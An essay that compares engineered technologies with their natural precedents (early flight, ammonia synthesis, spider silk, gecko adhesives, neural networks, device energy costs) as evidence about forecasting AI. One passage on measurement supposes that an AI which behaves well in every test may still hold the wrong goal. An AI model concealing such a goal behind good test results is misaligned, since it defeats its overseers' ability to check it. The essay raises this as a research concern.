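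Kokotajlo already knew when the Wrights flew when he chose the ratio of power to weight as his variable, but others, including Cayley, had chosen it in advance. A reader's letter of 1853, printed in *Scientific American* as "Flying", proposed measuring the ratio in birds and using it to dismiss hopeless projects. Chanute made the comparison. In 1890 the lightest steam engines weighed 60 pounds per horsepower, gas engines 88 and electric motors 130. By 1894 the inventor Hiram Maxim had a steam engine that weighed 8 pounds per horsepower, and Chanute judged it "light enough to make a beginning of artificial flight" if people could solve the other problems.

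However, a flying machine did not strictly need to match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, although the letter of 1853 claimed that any machine with a lower ratio was bound to fail. Chanute estimated that a fixed-wing machine in level flight could support 100 pounds per horsepower and devote half of that weight to the motor. It could therefore fly with a motor weighing 50 pounds per horsepower, a far worse ratio than a cruising bird's, although it would need more power to climb. Chanute's two figures for birds differ by a factor of three or four, so the date of "parity" depends on which figure is used.

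### Whether engines decided the decade

Kokotajlo concludes from the graph that insight and experiment determined who invented flight, but not in which decade. People working on the problem at the time would probably have emphasized control more. By Chanute's figures, engines had overtaken the muscles of cruising birds by 1894. Wright told the Chicago engineers that around that time an 8,000-pound machine lifted itself off the ground and reached 30 to 40 miles an hour, but failed because nobody could balance or steer it. Chanute called balance the most important and difficult problem remaining. Wright said in 1901 that once someone solved it "the age of flying machines will have arrived".

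In a letter of January 1904, which Shapell reproduces, the Wrights reported that their machine had "a surplus of power" over what level flight required, even with the engine barely up to speed. Control therefore seems to have been what was missing for most of the decade before 1903.

Kokotajlo's view has a fair amount of support. Poor engines were one reason so few people had worked on control. Introducing Wright in 1901, Chanute said that engineers had until recently avoided the subject, and that those who looked into it soon gave up because they had no light enough motor. When the Wrights took it up seriously in 1899, they needed only four years to fly and six to get the controls right. Even if somebody had mastered gliding in 1850, powered flight would still have had to wait for an engine.

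Kokotajlo also argues that more power makes design easier. He suggests that with engines a hundred times better, a crude frame with a rotor on each tip would fly. That supports his view that powered flight would have come eventually without the Wrights, but nobody had such engines in 1903, and builders could still fail badly with the ones they had. Samuel Langley of the Smithsonian Institution had flown steam-driven models in 1896, but he tested his full-sized machine twice in 1903 and its wings collapsed both times.

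Most likely, engines determined the earliest possible date for powered flight, and the difficulty of control caused most of the delay after about 1894. Kokotajlo's claim is right to within about ten years. A forecast that accurate would have been excellent in 1850, but much less useful in 1894 to anyone who had to prepare for powered flight.

### What flying animals still do better

Aircraft are now larger and faster than flying animals, but animals still do some things better. Harvey and colleagues note that no aircraft is as small as the smallest flying insects. Most birds can switch between stable and unstable flight by moving only the elbow and wrist, which lets them choose between steadiness and agility, and engineers find it difficult to control a drone that does the same. A bird's wings also absorb gusts much as a car's suspension absorbs bumps. Honeybees, with their tiny brains, find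 their way through cluttered spaces in wind, while robots usually build detailed three-dimensional maps that take a lot of memory and processing. Few people used flapping drones in 2023 because they were still hard to miniaturise, power and control.

Passengers never needed most of these abilities, and engineers built aircraft that carry people and cargo without reproducing the others. The aviation precedent therefore doesn't support expecting an AI with humanlike intelligence to also have humanlike concern for others.

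Animals became more useful to engineers after the aeroplane was invented. Bees judge their landings from how the scene seems to move past or expand, and biologists suggested using the same cue in flying robots. Indoor drones, which can't rely on satellite navigation, now commonly use it to estimate their speed. By the time engineers adopted this cue, they had the cameras, the mathematics and a specific problem to solve.

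### What people could learn from birds, and when

Whether something is possible looks like the easiest of the five questions a precedent might answer, and people had always been able to watch birds fly. Yet in an early-1900s essay in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, the astronomer Simon Newcomb objected that "the example of the bird does not prove that man can fly." Doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four. The condor, the largest flier he cited, weighs much less than a man and reportedly struggles to fly after a big meal. Newcomb considered it nearly proven that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air.

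Newcomb was right that birds prove only that things of about their size can fly. But his scaling law, as he admitted, applies only to machines built on the same model, and inventors could change the model. He also had better evidence than birds, because Lilienthal's gliders had already carried a man about 2,000 times. Those flights showed that wings could support a person, which left only the engine and the controls in doubt.

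People got some good design ideas from birds, such as the curved wing and probably the twisted wingtip, but also a very bad one, flapping, and they could not tell the good from the bad by watching. Birds also showed them how much power a pound of muscle produces, which was valuable, but not how much money or labour an aeroplane would take. The muscle figure helped them forecast the date of powered flight only once engines came close to it, in the 1890s. Cayley had reasoned in the same way in 1809 and was wrong by most of a century.

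Birds gave no useful guidance on how reliable the first machines would be. A bird meets gusts by instinct and lands safely almost anywhere. Lilienthal had spent only about five hours in the air over five years when he died. Percy Pilcher, a young English engineer who followed Lilienthal's methods, was showing his glider to members of the Aeronautical Society of Great Britain when it collapsed and killed him.

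## Nitrogen, silk, adhesives, molecular machines and neural networks: when engineering followed nature

Five other cases are well known enough to compare with flight: nitrogen fertiliser, spider silk, gecko adhesion, molecular machines and artificial neural networks. Because these cases are hand-picked, they can only suggest a pattern.

### Nitrogen: a quick factory and a slow cereal

The soil bacteria that supply plants with nitrogen use an enzyme called nitrogenase, which splits the two tightly bound atoms of nitrogen gas and makes ammonia. In the 1880s Hermann Hellriegel and Hermann Wilfarth showed that bacteria living in the roots of peas and other legumes do this for their hosts.

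In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber demonstrated an apparatus that made ammonia directly from nitrogen and hydrogen, and by 1913 Carl Bosch had a factory running. Their process shares little with the enzyme nitrogenase except the product. Nitrogenase works at soil temperature and ordinary pressure, while their process used an iron catalyst at 400 to 500 °C and more than 100 times atmospheric pressure. Bosch's colleagues found a good catalyst by running thousands of tests. Haber and Bosch couldn't have copied the enzyme, because nobody worked out its structure until 1992, and chemists still argue about how it splits nitrogen.

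The Haber-Bosch process now makes 200 million tons of fertiliser a year, according to *Predicting compatibility between ferredoxins and the Fe protein of nitrogenase*. Clauer, Nou and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Biology of Plants and Microbes for Agriculture, Environment, and Future Applications*, estimate that the process supplied nearly 80% of the nitrogen in human bodies and uses about 1% of the world's energy. Fertiliser also pollutes rivers and releases a strong greenhouse gas. So since the 1970s biologists have wanted wheat, rice and maize that fertilise themselves.

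In 1972 researchers moved the whole cluster of nitrogen-fixing genes from one bacterium into another, *E. coli*. More than fifty years later, nobody has done the same for a cereal, and Clauer and colleagues list the reasons. Oxygen destroys nitrogenase, the enzyme that fixes nitrogen, and leaves produce oxygen. The enzyme also consumes a lot of energy. Other proteins have to assemble a cluster of metal atoms and insert it into the enzyme's core, which fails unless the cell makes those proteins in the right amounts. *Unlocking associative nitrogen fixation in Poaceae* adds that NifD, a key component, is unstable.

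Progress is still incremental. In *Use of translational fusions to express functional Klebsiella oxytoca dinitrogenase reductase*, Okada, Wang and colleagues (2026) worked on NifH, the component that supplies nitrogenase with electrons. They joined two copies of NifH into one protein and produced it in the leaves of a relative of tobacco, inside mitochondria, the compartments where cells release energy. The protein worked when they extracted it in an oxygen-free chamber and mixed it with the rest of the enzyme, taken from bacteria. They say two major bottlenecks remain, loading the components with iron and sulphur and keeping them active.

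Other biologists change the bacteria around the cereal's roots instead of the cereal itself. The company Pivot Bio sells a mixture of two species whose nitrogen-fixing genes no longer switch off when a farmer applies fertiliser. Maize treated with it needs less fertiliser but still needs some. Unlike a factory, bacteria reproduce, and those that secrete ammonia tend to lose the ability because secreting it is a burden and mutations soon break the added genes. One team extended the time before this happened to 32 days by inserting several copies of the genes.

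Biologists have found a closer precedent than the pea. *Nitrogen Use Efficiency in Agriculture* describes a marine alga with a nitrogen-fixing compartment, the nitroplast. The nitroplast descends from a bacterium that lived inside the alga's ancestors and gradually became part of the cell, losing several essential genes. Complex cells can therefore fix nitrogen, but the alga took in an entire bacterium, so this doesn't show that wheat could do the same with transplanted genes.

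### Spider silk and gecko feet

Spider silk looked like an easier target because it's a protein, and genetic engineers know how to make proteins. Researchers published part of the gene for a spider's dragline, its strongest thread, in 1990. In 2002 the Canadian company Nexia, which also bred goats with silk protein in their milk, helped spin the first fibres from protein made in mammalian cells, but they were weaker than the spider's. In 2018 a team at Washington University in St. Louis matched natural silk for both strength and toughness, using very long proteins made in bacteria.

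Much of the difficulty was in the spinning. A spider stores its silk as a concentrated liquid and changes the acidity and salt content while drawing it out, so the molecules line up as the thread forms. Manufacturers needed some version of that process as well as the right protein. Companies have sold modest amounts of silk-like protein for clothing and cosmetics, but it has not become an ordinary industrial fibre. People who just wanted a strong thread had nylon by the late 1930s and Kevlar by the 1970s, neither of which uses spider protein.

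Work on copying gecko adhesion went much faster once biologists understood it. A gecko's toes have hundreds of thousands of tiny hairs with even finer split ends. In 2000 Kellar Autumn and colleagues measured the grip of a single hair, and in 2002 they showed that it comes mainly from van der Waals forces, the weak attraction between any two surfaces that are close enough together, so the shape of the hairs mattered more than their chemistry. A year later Andre Geim's group in Manchester made a patch of plastic hairs that stuck the same way, though it lost its grip after a few uses.

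By 2008 carbon nanotubes gripped clean glass several times as strongly as a gecko's foot, and in 2014 a Stanford researcher climbed a glass wall on gecko-inspired pads. Synthetic versions are worse than gecko feet at gripping dusty, uneven walls and at cleaning themselves with each step. Their main uses so far are specialised, such as grippers for robots that handle smooth objects. The first device came about one year after researchers explained how geckos stick, though people had watched geckos climb walls for more than two thousand years.

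### Molecular machines and the ribosome

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler predicted "assemblers", machines small enough to build things by placing individual molecules. He cited the ribosome as proof that such machines could exist. Ribosomes, which are in every living cell, read genetic instructions and join amino acids into proteins one at a time.

Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize for discovering a form of carbon, objected in 2001 that an assembler's fingers would be too fat to fit into the space where a reaction happens and too sticky to let go of an atom. Drexler replied in a published exchange two years later that he had never proposed such fingers and that ribosomes manage without them. Smalley then asked what an assembler based on enzymes and ribosomes could make, since they work in water and, he said, nothing that works that way produces steel or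 silicon chips. Drexler answered that his machines would hold the reacting molecules in place mechanically and need no water. The ribosome therefore gives little support to his design, because it isn't an example of the machine he was describing.

*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, partly answers Smalley. Ribosomes build enzymes, which in turn build materials other than protein, including the mineral in bone and the tough polymer in wood. But these materials all still grow in water, and the supplement treats stronger "dry" machines as something a much smarter designer might achieve.

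It also describes a successful forecast from a natural precedent. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books in the world would fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide, allowing 100 atoms per bit. He knew this was cautious, because DNA uses about 50. The supplement calls this remarkably prescient, and it was right about the direction of computing. But by the supplement's figures, a two-terabyte memory card more than sixty years later holds a fifty-seventh of that information in a chip 0.6 millimetres wide, which makes it roughly 6,000 times less dense than Feynman's cube. DNA was evidence that such dense storage was possible, but not of when engineers would achieve it.

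Three chemists shared the 2016 Nobel Prize for building molecular machines, including a light-driven motor made in 1999. In 2013 a group in Manchester made a ring-shaped molecule that travels along a thread and joins three amino acids in order. It works like a crude ribosome, but it took hours to form each bond, while a natural ribosome takes a fraction of a second. Nobody has built a general assembler, and the most productive molecular factories that engineers operate are still natural ribosomes inside bacteria and yeast genetically modified to make products such as insulin.

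### Neural networks

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described neurons as switches that are either on or off and showed that networks of them could calculate. The historian Matthew Cobb calls this account of the brain "complete rubbish" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). Real neurons vary the rate at which they fire and exchange many kinds of chemical signal, and an artificial network needs five to eight layers to imitate one of them. The simplification was still useful. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, a machine that learned from its mistakes by adjusting the strength of its connections, an idea he took from the psychology of learning. It could tell whether the next hole in a punched card would be on the left or the right.

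Around the same time, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from the visual cortex of cats. They found cells that respond to simple features such as lines, and further layers that respond to more complicated ones. Computer scientists turned a simplified version of this into the convolutional network, which recognises objects in images. It passes a small grid of weights, called a filter, over the whole picture:

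$$y_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} w_{ab}\,x_{i+a,\,j+b}$$

Here $x$ is the brightness of each pixel, $w$ is the filter and $y$ is how strongly the filter responds at each position. A three-by-three filter that detects vertical edges has only nine weights, however large the picture is. Later layers combine edges into shapes and shapes into faces. The brain has no known way of applying one set of connection strengths across the whole visual field, so even here engineers changed the design as they copied it.

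Kunihiko Fukushima built a network on these lines in 1980, and by 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs had trained one to read handwritten digits. The group used backpropagation, the usual way of calculating the adjustments for gradient descent. Backpropagation did not come directly from neuroscience, and according to Quanta Magazine it was central to making networks deeper. Networks still had about three layers in the 1990s, and reached dozens and then hundreds only in the 2010s, when programmers learned to run the calculations in parallel on faster chips. They now beat the best human players at chess and Go and predict the shapes of almost all known proteins.

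Researchers disagree about how much of neural networks' success comes from imitating the brain. An interviewee in Hurt's *AI and the Human Brain* thinks it is no coincidence that "the most biologically inspired models" perform best. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* argues that recent advances have moved away from neuroscience, and that transformers, the networks behind current language models, are strikingly unlike brains. Both views can be right, because learning by adjusting connections came from the study of brains and outperformed approaches without it, while many later improvements came from mathematics and hardware.

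### The five cases side by side

Nitrogen has two rows here because the factory and the cereal had such different histories.

| Case | Natural mechanism understood | First working version | Matches nature? | Copies the mechanism? | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia from a factory | Role of bacteria, 1880s; enzyme's structure, 1992 | 1909 | Yes in output, but needs great heat and pressure | No | Main source of nitrogen fertiliser |
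| Cereals that fix nitrogen | Genes and structure largely known by the 1990s | None | No | Yes, that is the aim | Single components work after extraction; helper bacteria on sale |
| Spider silk | Part of the protein, 1990; spinning, only partly | 2002 | In the laboratory, since 2018 | Mostly | Small-scale products |
| Gecko adhesion | 2000 to 2002 | 2003 | On clean, smooth surfaces | Yes | Specialised uses |
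| Molecular machines | Detailed structure of the ribosome, 2000 | 1990s for simple ones | No | Loosely | Laboratory devices, no general assembler |
| Neural networks | Early vision, from about 1959; learning, only partly | 1958 | Beyond it at many tasks, behind it at others | In part | In very wide use |

Some important technologies had no real model in nature. Bogatyrev and Bogatyreva (2009) note in *TRIZ Evolution Trends in Biological and Technological Design Strategies* that machines mostly rotate while animals mostly swing or pulse. Many bacteria do swim with a tiny rotary motor, but people had carts about five thousand years before anyone saw such a motor turn. Radio is a clearer example, because no known organism sends messages by radio waves. Heinrich Hertz first produced such waves deliberately in the late 1880s, and Guglielmo Marconi reported a signal across the Atlantic in 1901.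 The theory came from physics, and the lack of an animal precedent did not slow its development into a technology.

The absence of a biological precedent is poor evidence that something is hard to build, because natural selection can't easily reach a design that needs several changes at once. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that if five genes are useful only together and each is present in a tenth of the population, one individual in 100,000 has all five. A good design can therefore be missing from nature for reasons that don't apply to an engineer, who can make several changes at once.

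### How often biology and engineering agree

Vincent, Bogatyreva and colleagues (2006), in *Biomimetics*, reported only 12% similarity between the principles used to solve problems in biology and in technology. People quote this figure more than any other on the subject, and it's easy to misread as the share of problems that engineers solve in nature's way.

The study used TRIZ, a Soviet system for inventors that Genrich Altshuller developed from a large collection of patents. TRIZ describes a problem as a conflict between two goals and suggests solutions from a list of 40 "inventive principles". *Biomimetics with Trade-Offs* (Vincent, 2023) gives the example of a wasp that drills into wood to lay its eggs. The drill has to be long and thin, but a long thin drill buckles when pushed. The wasp's drill has three sliding parts, two of which grip the sides of the hole with backward-facing teeth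 while the third moves forward. The principles at work include dividing an object into segments and making it asymmetrical. Engineers at Imperial College London used the same arrangement in a steerable brain probe, although they had to make the probe soft, whereas the wasp's drill is stiff.

For the 2006 study, the team analysed about 500 biological phenomena and 2,500 conflicts. They sorted the conflicts into 36 kinds and, for each kind, listed the principles used in biology next to those in the engineering version. Two of the team, Bogatyrev and Bogatyreva, later printed both tables, so anyone can check the figure. Together the tables contain 301 different pairings of a conflict with a principle, and 33 of these appear in both. That gives 0.11, close to the published 0.12. For 14 of the 36 kinds of conflict, the two tables share no principles.

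But the right comparison is with chance. Lists of the same lengths drawn at random from the 40 principles would have had about 19 matching pairings, for a score of roughly 0.06. Biology and engineering rarely agree, but they do so nearly twice as often as random lists would.

The study's basis is also weak. Vincent himself wrote in 2023 that he knew of no record of which patents Altshuller used, and that nobody had tested the categories statistically. A different set of categories could give a different percentage. The study's other main finding is that technology tends to solve problems by using energy, while biology tends to use structure and information. This seems more reliable because it fits so many familiar machines. *Organismal Design and Biomimetics* gives the team's figures for using energy as 60% of the time in technology and 5% in biology.

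### Four conditions for a quick success

Four conditions might explain why some of these projects went quickly and others didn't: engineers can separate the function from the organism, they understand the mechanism, they can substitute a resource that nature lacks, and they can measure success easily. The entries below are judgement calls.

| Case | Separable? | Understood? | Substitute resource? | Cheap to measure? | Pace |
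|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia from a factory | Yes | No | Heat and pressure | Yes | Quick |
| Cereals that fix nitrogen | No | Largely | No | Parts of it | Slow |
| Spider silk | Partly | Partly | Little | Yes | Slow |
| Gecko adhesion | Yes | Yes | Some new materials | Yes | Quick |
| General molecular assembler | Partly | Largely | Proposed, not shown | No | Slow |
| Neural networks | Yes | No | Computation and data | Yes | Slow, then quick |

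Understanding the biological mechanism explains these successes and failures least well. Bosch's factory and neural networks both succeeded without it, and biologists know a great deal about nitrogenase but still can't get it to work in wheat. Only the gecko case clearly fits, since engineers made plastic hairs almost as soon as someone explained how the real ones work.

Quick, easy measurement helps but isn't enough. Bosch's colleagues could run thousands of trials because each one showed fairly soon how much ammonia a catalyst made. But silk still took decades, even though anyone can test a fibre by pulling it until it snaps. Okada and colleagues' test of their nitrogenase component takes thirty minutes, but testing one component gives little evidence about whether the whole system will work in a field.

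Being able to separate the function from the organism fits all six rows, which is a little suspicious because separability is much easier to judge in hindsight. In 1950 plenty of sensible people would have said that recognising a face required a living brain. The answer also depends on how one describes the function. "Make ammonia" separates easily from a bacterium, while "make wheat that fixes its own nitrogen" doesn't. Similarly, "make a strong thread" was a much easier task than "make spider silk".

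The substitute resource is probably the most useful of the four, because people can often look for one in advance. It explains the factory, and also flight, where the petrol engine replaced muscle. It also explains the delay in neural networks, since most of the basic ideas existed by 1989 but enough computing power came later. The gecko is the exception, because the first sticky patch depended more on fine manufacturing than on any resource that geckos lack.

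The most worrying condition for AI alignment is measurement. Chemists can test whether a flask contains ammonia, but an AI that behaves well in every test may still have the wrong goal. Developers have substitute resources, such as far more examples of considerate behaviour than any child sees and the ability to copy a successful system exactly, but nobody yet knows whether these can replace whatever makes people kind. The cases also raise a difficulty for Pope and Turner's suggestion that engineers borrow the way people come to care about others. Progress was slow where engineers had to stay close to nature's method, as with silk and nitrogen-fixing cereals, and gecko-inspired adhesives are the only clear exception. If alignment turns out to be tractable, the solution may be very different from the way children come to care about others, just as Bosch's factory fixed nitrogen very differently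 from a pea root.

### The comparison that AI Impacts planned

With only six rows and four conditions, it is easy to find a pattern by accident, especially when somebody has chosen the rows. Popular accounts of borrowing from nature make this worse. 99% Invisible's *The Borrowed Nature of Biomimicry* describes how Mercedes-Benz modelled a concept car on the boxfish in 2005, believing the fish was streamlined and stable. About a decade later, researchers found that the fish's shape is unstable, which helps it turn quickly among reefs. The company never corrected its account, so someone could easily count the car as a success.

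A better method would be to list the problems first and look up the results afterwards. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, announced a project of this kind in December 2019. AI Impacts' *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019) names 32 candidate problems, among them jumping, adhesiveness, tensile strength, detecting sound and the work of the liver. For each, the group planned to collect the best performance that evolution and engineers had achieved, over time where possible, and to ask:

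- How long do engineers take to reach half of nature's best performance, then to match it, double it and so on?
- What does the curve of their progress look like around the point where they draw level?
- How efficient, for the energy or mass it uses, is the first design that matches nature?
- How much longer do engineers need to beat nature on efficiency as well?
- How similar is that first matching design to nature's?

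The more similar the answers were across problems, the more confidently the group would have expected AI to follow the same course. The group has not published a finished comparison on the project's page, which still describes the work as in progress and without results. The questions also concern performance and efficiency, so even complete answers would have been better evidence about when AI matches human abilities than about whether it shares human concerns.

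## Cost: how engineered devices compare with evolved ones

AI Impacts has not finished its broad comparison, but it has completed a study of flight, and there is also an informal survey of devices such as dialysis machines and computer chips. Both of these smaller comparisons are about how much more a device costs to make or run than its natural counterpart.

The survey is an eight-page document with no named author or date. In *Biological anchors*, Scott Alexander (2022) credits its table to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI. The survey cites a news story from August 2018, and the researcher Ajeya Cotra used the comparison in a 2020 report, so Christiano probably wrote it between those dates.

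Christiano concluded that human artefacts typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as their biological counterparts to do the same job. Manufacturing costs were worse by a further factor of 100 to 10,000. He had expected the gap to be larger and less consistent.

### The survey's entries

The summary table at the top of the survey doesn't always match the calculations below it. "Payback period" here means how long a device must run to collect or store as much energy as it took to make.

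| Device and measure | Summary table | Detailed calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine, energy | 1,000 times worse | 100 to 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart, energy | 10 to 100 times worse | Same |
| Solar panel, efficiency | 10 times better | Slightly better |
| Solar panel, payback period | 10,000 times worse | Same |
| Chemical energy storage, payback period | 100 times worse | About 1,000 times worse |
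| V100 chip, computation per watt | 10 to 100 times worse | Same |
| V100 chip, manufacturing energy | 10,000 times worse | About 100,000 times worse |
| Camera sensor, performance for its power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse | About 1,000 times worse, as a best guess |
| Locomotion, energy | 100 times worse | None |

For energy storage, Christiano compared a plant that turns electricity into liquefied gas with a liver that turns sugar into fat. The plant needs about 20,000 hours to store as much energy as it took to build, roughly 1,700 times as long as the liver, which needs about 12. He also overestimated the area of a solar panel. He took a panel of 60 cells, each 156 millimetres square, to cover ten square metres, but it covers about one and a half. Panels are therefore several hundred times as heavy as rice leaves of the same area, rather than 50 times as he calculated.

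Such errors are forgivable in an informal document that aims to be right to within a factor of ten or so. But some are as large as the variation between devices, which makes it hard to tell how regular the gap is.

### A dialysis machine and a kidney

Christiano assumed that a dialysis machine draws 2 to 3 kilowatts and runs for ten hours a week per patient, which averages about 170 watts. He had no figure for the kidneys' power use, so he guessed half a watt, based on their making up about 0.5% of the body's mass and the body using about 80 watts. By these estimates, the machine uses 340 times as much power as the kidneys.

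Kidneys use much more energy than their mass suggests. Measured by oxygen consumption, they use around 440 kilocalories per kilogram per day, or 21 watts per kilogram. A pair weighing 300 grams therefore uses about 6.4 watts, which reduces the gap to a factor of 27.

However, averaged over a week, conventional dialysis removes small waste molecules at perhaps a tenth of the rate of two healthy kidneys, and it makes none of their hormones. For the same amount of filtering, the gap is back up to a factor of about 270. Christiano's answer holds up mostly by luck, because he made two errors of roughly a factor of ten in opposite directions.

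He also compared making a dialysis machine with making a kidney, measuring both in energy. A $15,000 machine can serve 15 patients, so each patient's share is $1,000, which he converted to 20,000 kilowatt-hours at five cents per kilowatt-hour. A 150-gram kidney contains about a quarter of a kilowatt-hour of protein and fat. The machine's figure is nearly 100,000 times the kidney's, a ratio he reduced to about 10,000 because he distrusted the dialysis industry's prices.

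### A chip and a brain

Nvidia introduced the V100, a chip for training neural networks, in 2017. Christiano credited it with 50 trillion arithmetic operations a second for 300 watts, and the brain with the equivalent of 1,000 trillion for 20 watts. The brain's advantage per watt is then

$$\frac{1000/20}{50/300} = 300$$

He thought this overstated the difference about tenfold. The chip moves more data for each operation than a brain seems to, and it calculates with 16-bit numbers where 8 bits would probably do. His figure for the brain was also at the top of his range, which started at 100 trillion. Correcting for all this left the chip about 30 times worse.

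The gap is smaller with 2026 hardware. Nvidia rates the B200, which many data centres now run, at about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second for 1,000 watts. Christiano's figure for the V100 was 40% of its rated maximum, and the same fraction for the B200 gives 1.8 trillion operations a second per watt. This reduces the brain's raw advantage from a factor of 300 to a factor of 28. The B200 figure already allows for 8-bit numbers, so only Christiano's other corrections still apply, and they bring the gap down to roughly a factor of ten.

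Uncertainty about how much computation the brain does matters more than any of this. Alexander reports that Joe Carlsmith, an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated that the brain performs between $10^{13}$ and $10^{17}$ operations a second. If the lowest figure is right, the B200 is more than three times as efficient as the brain, but if the highest is right, the brain is nearly 3,000 times as efficient as the B200.

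The gap in manufacturing cost has also narrowed. Christiano estimated that matching a brain would take twenty V100s at $3,000 each, and he converted their total cost to 1.2 million kilowatt-hours. The protein and fat in a brain contain about two kilowatt-hours. About half a B200 now matches the performance of those twenty chips. If a B200 costs around $6,000 to make, the ratio between chips and brain has fallen from 600,000 to a little over 30,000.

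### Beef costs a hundred times as much as itself

A bigger problem with the manufacturing comparisons is that they measure devices by price and living tissue by energy. Christiano converted each device's price to energy at five cents per kilowatt-hour, but for living tissue he counted only the energy in its ingredients and a little for assembly. He thought this might bias the comparison in evolution's favor by up to a factor of ten.

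One can test the method on beef, which has both a market price and an energy content as tissue. At the European price of €7.60, or roughly $9, a kilogram of beef converts to about 180 kilowatt-hours. At the 1.5 kilocalories per gram that Christiano used for liver, the same kilogram contains less than two kilowatt-hours. The estimate based on price is therefore about 100 times the estimate based on tissue, even though both describe the same beef.

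The price of beef covers land, wages, slaughter and transport, and the price of a chip covers similar expenses. A cow also eats far more energy than ends up in its meat, and the tissue figure leaves out the difference. So perhaps two orders of magnitude of any manufacturing gap come from the method of comparison. Animals seem to build complicated structures extraordinarily cheaply, but their advantage is probably much smaller than the survey suggests.

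### Albatrosses, butterflies and jumbo jets

The choice of measure can matter even more than the quality of the data. A good example is AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020), which compares two animals with nine machines in two ways. One is how far each travels per unit of energy. The other multiplies that distance by the flyer's mass, so that moving something heavy earns more credit. Seven of the eleven are enough to show the pattern:

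| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 1.4 to 3.0 | 240 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.39 to 0.83 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus A320 | 0.33 to 0.61 | 0.0078 |
| Gossamer Albatross, a pedal-powered aircraft | 0.19 to 0.46 | 2 to 4.6 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.065 to 0.36 | 100,000 to 600,000 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm, a model aeroplane | 0.086 to 0.16 | 32 |
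| Wright Flyer | 0.022 to 0.061 | 0.08 to 0.18 |

If the comparison accounts for both mass and distance, the albatross beats the best machine, the 747, by a factor of about 2 to 8, but several machines beat the butterfly. If it accounts only for distance, the butterfly beats the best machine, the model aeroplane, by a factor of 3,000 to 20,000.

The two measures differ only by a division:

$$\frac{\text{distance}}{\text{energy}} = \frac{1}{\text{mass}} \times \frac{\text{mass} \times \text{distance}}{\text{energy}}$$

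Dividing by mass makes an enormous difference, because a monarch weighs about half a gram and a loaded 747 about 300 tonnes. The albatross's lead over the 747 is less than tenfold when mass is divided out and more than 100,000-fold when it isn't.

Neither measure takes speed into account. A 747 flies roughly fifteen times as fast as an albatross, so if we multiplied the first measure by speed, the aeroplane would win by a factor of about 2 to 9. *The influence of flight style on the aerodynamic properties of avian wings* reports that bird wings also do worse than aeroplane wings on another common measure, the ratio of lift to drag. Bird wings' smaller size, lower speed, rough surfaces and flexibility may all contribute.

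AI Impacts considers its results weak evidence about what either evolution or engineers could achieve. It chose the examples informally and found no data on tiny drones, which might have done well. It also did not count the energy that flyers took from the wind, which albatrosses are expert at using. The mass-times-distance scores are all within a factor of 100 of each other, and AI Impacts takes this as some evidence that performance has a natural range that would be hard to exceed by much.

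### Why the gap might be steady, and why it might not

A consistent gap between engineered and evolved devices would be useful because we could apply it to devices that nobody has built yet. Cotra's report did something like this for AI, allowing for one order of magnitude in nature's favour.

Evolution might outperform engineers by a similar factor on every kind of device, at least on qualities that both were improving. Both search through huge numbers of designs, and both may still be far from the best. If so, how well each does might depend mostly on how much it has searched, and very little on whether the object is a kidney or an eye. Evolution has searched for longer.

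If this were right, engineers should be catching up at a similar rate in every field, but Christiano's historical notes suggest that they aren't. He estimated that chips became about 1,000 times more efficient between 2000 and when he wrote. Solar panels took about half a century to become 100 times cheaper, and camera sensors apparently improved little between 2003 and 2008. A survey in 2000 would have put chips about 30,000 times behind the brain, far outside the range that looked regular in 2018.

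The choice of devices may also make the gap look more consistent than it is. Christiano could include only organs that somebody had tried to replace. As he noted, a substitute 100 times less efficient would often be useless inside a patient, so nobody invests in one. He left out most of what the liver does because nobody understood it well enough to copy, and the hardest comparisons are probably missing for the same reason.

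### Wings with more than one job

A steady gap also depends on how strongly natural selection favoured the quality being compared. Bird wings are a good test because efficient flight matters so much to some birds. Walters, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced the outlines of 1,139 spread wings in *Theoretical morphospace reveals mixed optimisation of the avian wing planform*. They generated a grid of 506 possible shapes, including some that no living bird has, discarded 75 whose outlines crossed themselves, and calculated how well the rest should perform. They then checked where real wings fell on the resulting map.

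One of their four measures was aspect ratio, the square of a wing's length divided by its area. Long, narrow wings have a high aspect ratio and reduce the energy needed for travel. Albatrosses and other birds that soar over the sea came closest to the best shape, but averaged only 65% similarity to it. Birds that catch insects in flight did much better on the combination of qualities their hunting requires, averaging over 90%.

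An albatross also has to turn often to use the wind and land to breed, and very long wings make landing difficult. Some birds signal with their wings too. Walters says in the University of Bristol's *Most birds have not evolved optimal wing-shapes for flight, study finds* that for many birds "good enough is good enough when it comes to flight."

The similarity scores describe flat outlines of fully spread wings, which a bird holds for only a small part of each beat, and they don't account for body size. A score of 65% also doesn't mean that an albatross wastes 35% of its energy. But another Bristol study, *Morphological constraints in hymenopteran forewings limit flight efficiency optimization* (Fadel, Milla Carmona and colleagues, 2025), also found that evolved wings are suboptimal. The forewings of bees, wasps, ants and sawflies fell short of even the best compromise between low drag, high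 lift and resistance to breaking, so the trade-off among those three demands can't fully explain the shortfall.

Jim Usherwood, whose work on flapping wings came up earlier, is more impressed by evolution. The Royal Veterinary College (2026) reports his finding that broad wings and fins are most efficient at low speeds and slender ones at high speeds. If so, a wing that seems poor by a general standard may be very good at the speed the animal needs.

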